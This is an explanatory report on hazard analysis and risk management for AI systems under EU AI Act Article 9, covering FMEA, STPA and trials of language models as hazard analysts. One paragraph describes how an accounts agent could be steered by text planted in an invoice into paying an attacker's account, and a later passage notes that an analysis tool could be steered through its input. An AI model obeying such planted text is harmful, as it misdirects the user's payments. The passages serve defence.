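The EU AI Act will make a similar loop compulsory for high-risk AI systems. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, calls risk management a "continuous iterative process" that runs throughout the system's life. It has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
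2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that come to light through data collected after the launch.
4. Adopt measures to address the risks.

The wording of these steps is untidy. The fourth refers only to the risks in the first, which concern intended use, but a later paragraph requires providers to reduce the risks from all the steps as far as technically feasible. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) noted that the original proposal listed estimating the risk as a separate step from "risk analysis", which normally includes it. Schuett suggested deleting "analysis" or changing the second step, but the final text still has the overlap.

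Article 9 also requires providers to establish, implement, document and maintain their risk management system. The proposal did not define these verbs, so Schuett suggested definitions. A company has established the system when the responsible managers have approved its policies and procedures, and has implemented it when employees understand and follow them. The company documents the system by describing it in writing, in a form that it can show to an authority, and maintains it by reviewing it regularly and updating it when necessary.

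The Act has other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy. Schuett describes Article 9 as a backup for these, because some risks will remain even if a provider meets them all. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development or by giving users adequate technical information.

The testing rules address one danger of a late analysis by preventing providers from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. Providers must test before launch, and earlier in development where appropriate, against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Recital 65, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 9*, also calls for providers to justify and document significant decisions, much as AI Hazard Management does.

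### When Article 9 applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because the supporting standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Article 9 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the availability of standards. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Under the current law, Article 9 will therefore apply from those dates even if the standards are late again.

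The earlier date probably applies to the grid fault detector. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, and under the 2026 regulation a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

Cars and trains come under their own EU legislation, so Article 9 does not apply to them directly, but lawmakers intend to add corresponding requirements to that legislation. The 2026 regulation treats machinery the same way, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

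Providers of other products may already manage risks under a different EU law, and Article 9 of the AI Act allows them to combine the two procedures. The Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where product laws already give at least equal protection, so that providers can skip the matching parts of the Act.

Systems already on the market have a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool for private companies that goes on sale in November 2027 could avoid Article 9 for years. The exemption might discourage improvements, since a provider that wants to retrain its model to correct for drift must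 first decide whether the new version counts as a significant change.

### The draft standard

Article 9 gives little detail about how to carry out its four steps. The finished version of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18228, is supposed to provide it. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that conforms to it also meets the corresponding legal requirements. The draft doesn't have this effect yet.

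The standards for high-risk AI are well behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second one that August. It then adopted a temporary shortcut, described in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft is approved in public consultation, CEN-CENELEC can publish it without the usual formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. That saves time, but the first version could contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

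CEN-CENELEC finalised the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union federation. The consultation began in May 2026. It closed in Finland on 9 July, according to SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), and in Germany four months later. CEN-CENELEC forecast publication on 30 March 2027, which would give providers of stand-alone systems about eight months to adapt.

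By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for the AI Act had appeared, on quality management. Luxembourg's government website Portail Qualité lists it as EN 18286:2026 and lists prEN 18228 as still under development, along with a planned checklist for managing AI risks. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

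The draft has twelve clauses. The first three cover its scope, references and definitions. The others correspond only partly to the steps of AI Hazard Management:

| Clause | Subject | Nearest part of AI Hazard Management |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Management responsibilities, staff competence, acceptability criteria, risk management plan and file | Acceptance criteria; documentation |
| 5 | Risk management and the life cycle | Repeating the loop at each stage |
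| 6 | Risk analysis: intended purpose, misuse, hazards and estimation | Filtering the list; measuring |
| 7 | Risk evaluation | Comparing results with the criterion |
| 8 | Testing, including in real-world conditions | Measuring |
| 9 | Risk control and its verification | Treating; measuring again |
| 10 | Overall residual risk | None |
| 11 | Review of risk management | None as a separate step |
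| 12 | Activities before and after the launch | Monitoring and maintenance |

Annexes give examples of hazards, an overview of the process, and advice on fundamental rights and on evidence for acceptability criteria. Two more cover ISO 31000 and the draft's relationship to the AI Act.

Makers of medical devices will find much of this familiar. CEN-CENELEC based the draft on established product safety methods and took the definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The draft also relies on prEN 18229-1, an unfinished companion standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

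### Differences between the process and the draft

AI Hazard Management measures how much each root cause affects the system, while the draft standard addresses the risk to people. A grid fault detector that loses three percentage points on noisy recordings may pass its robustness test, but the provider can't tell from that figure alone how many fires the detector would fail to prevent or how much damage they would do. To estimate that, the provider would also need to know how often faults occur, how often the measurements are noisy, and what other protection the grid has.

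The draft also differs from AI Hazard Management in considering misuse early. AI Hazard Management presents misuse mainly as a result of poor transparency to users. Suppose a ranking tool is intended only to set the order in which recruiters read applications, but a recruiter uses it to reject everyone outside the top ten. Good applicants could be rejected even if the data and the model are sound, and a team that looked for faults only in the data and the model would miss the problem.

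AI Hazard Management has the project team set its own criteria, while the CEN-CENELEC draft makes management responsible for the policy for setting them. This should make it harder for a team facing a deadline to relax its criteria. AI Hazard Management also lets the team choose whichever treatment suits it best, while the draft gives an order of preference.

If the system can't meet a criterion, AI Hazard Management can still be completed by adding a warning and extra safeguards. Article 9 also requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider has to judge the overall risk too, because many small risks can add up to a large one even if the system passes every separate test.

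A provider could use AI Hazard Management during development and feed the results into the process in the draft. For the grid fault detector, the noise test would help the provider estimate how often the system misses a fault, and the reasons for excluding discriminative bias would go into the risk management file.

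## How are hazards found that no list contains?

A list includes only failures that someone has already described. Many AI teams look for others by brainstorming. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), brainstorming finds fairly explicit harms connected with a system's main purpose, but often misses problems in the components and in how they control one another.

Safety engineers use more systematic methods, and researchers have tried two of them on AI. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts break a system into parts and consider how each could fail. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they map who or what controls each part of the system and work out when each instruction would be dangerous.

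A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a program that predicts late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. Its alarm prompts the doctor to consider a blood test, and the doctor decides what to do. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (*From Silos to Systems*, 2024) analysed the program with STPA while it ran in the background for research, before any doctor relied on it.

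### Taking the system apart

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, first on military technology and later in the Apollo programme. In the version that Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied to an image generator, the analysts take six steps:

1. They list the system's functions, or the steps of a process.
2. For each one, they list the ways it could go wrong, known as failure modes.
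3. They describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. They identify the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. They identify how anyone would notice the failure and score how hard it is to detect, from 1 to 10.
6. They multiply the three scores to get the Risk Priority Number, and use it to decide what to fix first.

One function of the sepsis tool is to show an alarm. It could show no alarms at all, miss some of the infected babies, show too many alarms, or show an alarm for the wrong baby. Analysts can go through the same possibilities for every function to find failures that nobody has recorded before. They need only a description of what the tool is supposed to do.

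The Risk Priority Number is less useful than the list of failures. Suppose the analysts give two failures of the sepsis tool these scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk Priority Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes, and an infected baby gets no alarm | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| The program runs slowly, and doctors wait for results | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

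A team that started with the highest number would fix the slow program before the crash that could kill a baby. The scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplying counts it as exactly two and a half times as bad, and there is no reason to think it is. Multiplying also magnifies small disagreements. If a colleague scores the slow program one point higher on each scale, its number rises from 64 to 125.

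A team can lower the number without making the failure rarer. Adding a check that reduces the difficulty of detection from 8 to 2 cuts the number by three quarters. The lower number is reasonable only if someone notices the failure in time to help the baby. A simple precaution is to review every failure with a very high severity first, whatever its number.

The detection scale is also easy to reverse by mistake. A high score has to mean that a failure is hard to detect, as it does in the 2023 study. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the reverse scale but still treats a higher product of the scores as a higher risk. A team that followed that description would rank the failures it could most easily detect highest.

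Occurrence is hard to score for a new AI system because there is little experience to go on. One of the researchers interviewed for the 2022 paper said of future social risks, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, also goes through a system piece by piece. Analysts combine each quantity in the design with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". For the sepsis tool's risk score, these would suggest a missing score, one that is too high or low, and one that arrives late. But analysts can only recognise a deviation if they know what the system is meant to do, and the semantic gap makes that difficult for many AI systems. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against HAZOP partly for this reason. They also considered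 it a poor fit for a system that may have an adversary.

### Safety as a control problem

Serious accidents can happen even when the most carefully tested part of a system works as designed. Google has a program that reduces the computing resources reserved for a service if the service isn't using them all. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, describe how this program contributed to a major outage in 2021. The program received too low a usage figure for a critical service and correctly calculated a smaller allowance from it. Google's software delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a notice. When the cut took effect, the service no longer had enough resources.

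Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program adjusted allowances and less to where its information came from. An FMEA could have covered the usage figure if someone had listed its calculation as a separate function. STPA requires analysts to examine the information as well as the instructions.

STPA grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. In the early 2000s, she argued that safety is a property of a whole system, because accidents can result from interactions between parts that each work as intended. Leveson and John Thomas set out the method's four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

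The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which can be losses of anything that the people affected by the system value. For the sepsis tool, Rismani and colleagues listed death or injury, wasted time, damaged reputations, breaches of patients' privacy and poor quality of care or technology.

They then look for hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. The system's designers or users must be able to do something about these states. A late diagnosis is a hazard in this sense, but the bacteria on the ward are not, although they are a potential source of harm. The other two hazards in clinical use are that the doctor misunderstands the tool's output and that the doctor wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics.

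Analysts can also treat the system's development as the system to be analysed. When Rismani and colleagues did this for data collection, the STPA hazards were problems such as a mislabelled training set, which would count as AI hazards in the vocabulary used so far. A less obvious hazard was that the data might include measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model could learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion, do well on old records, and then warn doctors about babies they were already worried about. The list of 24 AI hazards has no specific entry for this, though "lack of data understanding" comes close.

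Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers and the things they control. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It sends control actions down and receives feedback from below. Each controller has a process model, its picture of what it controls. In the hospital, the doctor controls the laboratory by ordering tests and the baby's treatment by prescribing drugs.

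The tool's place in the diagram depends on the hospital's rules, even if the software is the same. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm is a control action and the tool is a controller above the doctor.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe: someone or something fails to give it, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. If the hospital makes the alarm binding, the results might look like this:

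| Control action | Missing | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool raises an alarm | An infected baby sets off no alarm | A healthy baby sets off an alarm | The alarm comes after the best time for treatment | The alarm keeps sounding after a doctor has responded |
| The doctor orders a blood test | An infected baby goes untested | A healthy baby has a needless test | The test comes too early to show the infection | Does not apply to a single order |
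| The doctor prescribes antibiotics | An infected baby goes untreated | A healthy baby suffers side effects | Treatment starts after the infection has spread | The course ends before the infection clears |

Rismani and colleagues, who divided the possibilities slightly differently, identified twelve unsafe control actions among these three relationships. A full entry also describes the context and names the hazard, as in "the doctor does not order a blood test when the alarm has sounded for an infected baby, which leads to a late diagnosis". The context is needed because not ordering a test is right for a healthy baby.

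**Causes.** Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct action could still fail to have its effect. Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort the causes into four groups, which would apply to the blood test as follows:

- The controller behaves wrongly. The doctor has seen so many false alarms that another one no longer seems important.
- The feedback is wrong or missing. The alarm appears on a screen that nobody is watching.
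- The control action never arrives. The doctor orders the test, but the hospital's computer system loses the order.
- The controlled process behaves wrongly. The laboratory mixes up two samples.

Each cause suggests a requirement, such as a limit on false alarms per shift or an alarm that stays on the screen until someone acknowledges it. The requirements can conflict. If a team reduces false alarms by making the tool less sensitive, the tool will also miss more infected babies.

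Testing the model's accuracy would show how many false alarms to expect, but it would not reveal any of these four problems. The list of 24 AI hazards would help a little more because its transparency entry covers users who misunderstand the system, but it would not lead a team to the lost order or the unwatched screen.

The same questions help with the accounts agent that exposed gaps in the list. Paying a supplier is a control action, and it is unsafe if the bank account in the invoice doesn't belong to the supplier. The agent might pay anyway because it gets the account details from the invoice, so anyone who can put text into an invoice can influence the payment. Analysts could find this weakness without having heard of hidden instructions. They could then require the agent to pay only into accounts on a separate register.

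The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is better suited than STPA to hazards that build up gradually, because it examines how everyday work varies. Analysts describe each activity's inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then look for variations that could reinforce one another. On a busy night, a nurse might record readings a little late, a doctor might check alarms in batches, and the laboratory might collect samples less often. None of these variations is unusual, but together they could delay a diagnosis by hours. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and FRAM to the oversight of AI agents inside AI companies and found that the two methods revealed different problems.

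### Trials on AI systems

For the 2022 paper, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people whose work at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Each participant then discussed how the method might apply to an AI system they had assessed. The interviewer alternated which method came first.

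Participants liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA. Many thought FMEA would need to be combined with a deep understanding of the social setting, since its steps don't require analysts to consider how people interact with the system. They thought STPA handled this better, but some worried that its arrows for control and feedback would oversimplify human relationships. They also expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams, and wanted evidence that it worked before they invested in it. These are first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of the obstacles to adopting the methods than of which one finds more hazards.

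In 2023, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to an image generator. They studied it in three parts: the preparation of its training data, a product that combines the generator with filters, and a filmmaker's use of that product to plan a video. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated image generators. The lead author then analysed each part once with each method.

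| Part of the system | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the generator with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

Both FMEA and STPA revealed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups. The image generator would then work less well for artists from those groups. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem discussed for image generators. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for safety requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the right filters. The STPA diagram included the teams, while the FMEA covered only the filtering steps.

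Both methods produced 47 findings, but this doesn't show that they are equally good. The same person did both analyses from the same material, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. One method also counts failure modes and the other unsafe control actions, so the totals aren't directly comparable. The findings were predictions, so the study couldn't show which would become real problems. Rismani and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

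*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Twenty-nine modelled only the system's operation, which leaves out AI hazards that arise during development. Qi and colleagues therefore created DeepSTPA, which adds the stages of development and the layers of calculation inside the model to the control structure.

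Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error, with rewards for good behaviour. When they analysed the system's development, they found that a developer might leave a secondary goal out of the reward. When they analysed its layers, they found that one layer might process images too coarsely and lose information the car needs. They judged that STPA identified hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but that DeepSTPA was more expensive and more difficult.

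This comparison is weak evidence that DeepSTPA is better. Qi and colleagues rated their own method and report neither the hours spent nor the total number of hazards found. Their baseline was an earlier STPA of a simple braking system with sensors, a controller and brakes, so it included nothing about training a model. Ordinary STPA can cover development too, as the image generator study showed. The layers are a more original addition, but they may be hard to analyse in other models. The image generator study left out the model's internal design because it was difficult to divide into components or draw as a control structure.

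Besides the sepsis tool, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed an experimental insulin pump whose program adjusts the dose without human approval, and found 17 unsafe control actions in its operation. In their diagram, the program relied on a glucose sensor for information about the patient, and the patient had no direct feedback link to the program or the pump. In the case studies, they also found a kind of cause that is unusual in conventional equipment. Developers can retrain or update a model, or people can find new uses for it, faster than anyone adapts the safeguards.

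Crombie (2025) presented an STPA of a language-processing tool with 13 control structures. In one, the developer is the controller and tunes the model using training results as feedback. The developer's process model is the false-positive rate achieved so far, which must reach a required rate. An analysis that begins with losses can therefore lead to a measurable requirement.

### Time and disagreement

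The *STPA Handbook* says that STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods, but its authors also developed STPA. In the image generator study, each analysis took 10 to 12 hours with either method, not counting the interviews and workshops.

STPA takes longer on larger projects. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers worked part-time for five months on Google's pilot study. MIT's *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a smaller analysis that took three people about 50 hours over four months. It examined a programme that selects training material on generative AI, and the presenters called the results accurate but not exhaustive.

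Google has kept using the method. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) reports that one of its engineers has applied STPA and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of critical systems over five years. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that each analysis takes some weeks of an engineer's work, and that their teams found hundreds of scenarios before these could cause an outage. This is the best evidence that STPA is practical in a large company, but it is weaker evidence that STPA prevents accidents, because Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't say how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage or how many another method would have found.

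Analysts also need training. When Google first taught its staff to draw control structures, each of the seven participants brought a different software system. The instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful comments.

Analyzing even a small system can produce a lot of material. The three analyses of the sepsis tool, covering its data, its model and its use, identified 33 unsafe control actions. According to the accompanying guide, each one should have at least two to five causes, which would give 66 to 165 scenarios. This workload is one reason researchers are trying to automate parts of the method with language models.

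STPA also doesn't show which of those scenarios matter most, because the analysts don't estimate probabilities. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard requires an estimate of each risk, so a provider that uses STPA will need another method to make those estimates. FMEA does produce a ranking, but its Risk Priority Number can't be used as an estimate of risk, because it is a product of ranks and includes how hard the failure is to detect.

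Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards, even when they work from the same sources. They consider this normal for such methods, which at least record the analysts' judgements so that others can check them. None of the trials above measured how much separate analysts agree. In the image generator and sepsis studies, one person led the analysis and the co-authors commented on it. Such comments can catch mistakes, but they don't show what another analyst would have found working independently.

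### No method proves that a list is complete

At a conference, Klein (2025) described the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". This has some basis, because the four types of unsafe control action are meant to cover every way a control action can be unsafe. Analysts who check all four for each action won't overlook a whole type.

But analysts check only the actions in their diagram. To keep the analysis of the sepsis tool simple, Rismani and colleagues left out the nurses and parents. If a nurse sees the alarm first and has to pass it on, the analysis will miss every hazard that arises from that step. Analysts can also overlook a loss at the start, or fail to imagine the context in which a harmless action becomes dangerous. FMEA has the same limit, because analysts can't find the failures of a function they haven't listed.

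Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their results. The overlap between their lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards they all missed, by a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it found half of all the hazards, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

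The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, but neither is likely to be true. Two teams with the same training will tend to notice the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones, so the number of undiscovered hazards is probably higher than the estimate.

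## How well do language models carry out hazard analysis?

STPA can produce more scenarios than a team has time to write down. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. With STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and four types of cause for each, analysts may end up with 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. The number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at up to 16 for each, though the paper calls this growth exponential. A large system still means a lot of work, because each scenario may lead to a requirement that someone has to write, trace back to a hazard and revise when the design changes.

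Much of the writing in hazard analysis follows a fixed pattern, which suits language models. In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' framework, people choose the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model then drafts the unsafe control actions and scenarios, and an engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a tool that does more of the work. It turns an engineer's short description into requirements, proposes hazards and suggests risk ratings, and the engineer corrects the requirements and hazards along the way.

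*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* argues that help from language models could let software engineers and data scientists with little safety training carry out hazard analysis. But they are the least likely to notice a model's mistakes, so it matters how many it makes.

### From a water heater to an aircraft's brakes

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) reports an early test in which the researchers asked ChatGPT about a water heater. They described three versions of the heater, each more complex than the last, and asked 78 yes-or-no questions based on STPA's types of unsafe control action, such as whether the water could exceed 90°C if the controller switched the heater on too early. Both researchers then marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

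Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. According to one answer, the valve letting water into the tank had no effect on the temperature of the water flowing out, although incoming cold water would cool the tank.

Other early tests also found that models needed supervision. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of a car's emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand. They found it too unreliable without human intervention, but thought that a carefully designed collaboration might outperform human experts. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, automated as much of a hazard analysis for cars as they could, but still considered expert review crucial. Kaya, Bovell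 and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM by themselves and found weaknesses in both models' analyses.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported much better results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could also read the control structure diagram. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes. People familiar with STPA judged 78% of the unsafe control actions and 98% of the scenarios correct and useful.

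The second figure is too high. The prompt included some hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the paper defines a scenario as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system. If those 22 are counted as incorrect, 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) were correct and useful. The brake example also comes from the *STPA Handbook*, which may have been in the model's training data.

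Neither percentage measures how many hazards the model missed. An engineer can quickly delete a wrong scenario but can't tell from the model's output which scenarios are missing.

GPT-4o did better at checking links between hazards and losses. In 75 hazard-loss pairs from the handbook, it found every link recorded there. It also proposed some links that were missing from the handbook, and at least one of these should have been included, the link between needless exposure of a bystander to radiation and physical injury to a bystander.

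Similarity to an expert's worksheet can be a misleading measure of how well a model carries out HAZOP, because a worksheet can share most of the expert's vocabulary and still describe events that could not happen. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared their worksheets with one by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one cent. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so these figures are out of date as a measure of what the best models can do.

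### Assigning a risk class

Under ISO 26262, carmakers also have to give each hazardous event a risk class, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). It determines how strict the safety requirements for the relevant parts of the car must be. Engineers rate three things:

- **Severity**, from S0 to S3: how bad the injuries would be.
- **Exposure**, from E0 to E4: how likely the car is to be in that situation.
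- **Controllability**, from C0 to C3: how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a class. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines the class. A sum of 10 means class D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower means QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had assessed in industrial projects. In every case a car produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speed and traffic vary. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases, and gave the models three solved examples with each case.

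GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 score for the ASIL, 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a class is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of cases the model placed in the class that belong there, and recall (R) is the share of cases belonging to the class that the model placed there.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide when the dangerous cases are rare. If 70 of 100 cases are QM and the other 30 are divided among A, B and C, a program that always answers "QM" is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for QM and zero for the other classes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.21.

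GPT-5.5 chose the right class in 41.5% of the cases. For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a few fixed rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Controllability was the hardest rating to get right, with a best score of 0.216. In one case, a car travelling at 40 km/h was already slowing down, with someone crossing the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated exposure E4 and severity S3, and they rated controllability C1 because the driver had a realistic chance to avoid the person. Together, these ratings give class B. The model gave the same exposure and severity but rated controllability C3, which gives class D.

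Overestimating the class would make the car more expensive to develop. Underestimating it is more dangerous, and the models did this more often when the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning before answering. Without that instruction, the models gave QM to 14.9% of the cases that belonged in A, B or C. With it, they gave QM to 41.0%. For class C, the highest in the data, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Overall accuracy still improved for at least six of the nine models, probably because QM is so common, so a team that looked only at accuracy could have chosen the more dangerous prompt.

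The models' hazard descriptions were plausible but often generic. Models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but scored only about 0.2 out of 1 for the chain of events and its setting. They left out details such as bends, slippery surfaces and surrounding traffic. They may have lost some marks unfairly. In one example, the engineers described the car as going downhill and the model described it as on a straight road, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope.

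SAFARI has no human score to compare with the models' scores. Two engineers who reviewed the cases agreed on about 90% of the ratings, but they were checking existing assessments, which is easier than making new ones. The benchmark covers only one malfunction. It includes no Claude models, and GPT-6 and Gemini 4 are newer than the models tested. No test of either on hazard analysis seems to have been published yet, so how well they assign risk classes is unknown.

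Some evidence suggests that models have the same weakness outside the car industry. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025) tested ChatGPT on FMEA and related tasks for six consumer products. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that the study found models adequate at thinking of hazards but weak at numerical risk assessment.

### Can a model's draft narrow the search?

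A draft can also affect the person who reviews it. Siddique argues that an AI-written analysis casts a "competence shadow", by which analysts become less likely to think of hazards that the AI missed. The paper gives four reasons:

- The draft sets the categories in which the analyst thinks.
- Checking the draft takes time away from looking for other hazards.
- Analysts doubt a finding of their own if the AI didn't have it.
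- Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

Siddique turns this into a calculation. Suppose an analyst working alone finds 85% of the safety issues and the AI finds 65%. The four effects multiply the analyst's chance of finding an issue the AI missed by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. Together, the AI and the reviewer then find

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68,

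or 68%, which is worse than the analyst alone. The paper compares this with three other ways of working:

| Way of working | Share of safety issues found |
|---|---|
| One analyst, no AI | 85% |
| The AI writes a draft and one analyst reviews it | 68% |
| Analysts do the analysis, and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their findings | 88% |
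| An analyst finishes a first analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages are theoretical, based on values that Siddique chose to be plausible and says nobody has measured in safety engineering. Some of the assumptions are also harsh. One is that an analyst who spends 30% of the time on independent search keeps only 30% of the chance of finding each issue. In practice, the first hours of a search probably find more than the last.

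The calculations also have problems. The paper says that a draft does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of the issues, but its own formula gives about 84%. The 88% for separate work comes almost entirely from having three analysts instead of one. With a single analyst, the same formula gives 84%, slightly less than that analyst finds alone, which can't be right because adding the AI's findings can't shorten the analyst's list.

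The underlying worry is still reasonable. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Carlucci and colleagues used a model to draft scenarios for their own STPA, and they warn that doing so can skew which scenarios get considered.

On the other hand, Diemert and Weber found that reading ChatGPT's explanations made them think critically and often led to insights that weren't in the answers. They valued even the incorrect explanations. However, they were asking about one control action at a time rather than reviewing a finished list. An experiment could settle the disagreement by having safety engineers analyse the same system with an AI draft, without one, or with AI help only after their own attempt. Siddique calls for such studies.

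### Analysing the analysis tool

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that a hazard analysis tool can itself contribute to an accident, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist or leaving no record of which model wrote which entry. So they applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools as a class, treating the model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. The hazards they found included that the tool might email a report before anyone had resolved its errors, and that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis.

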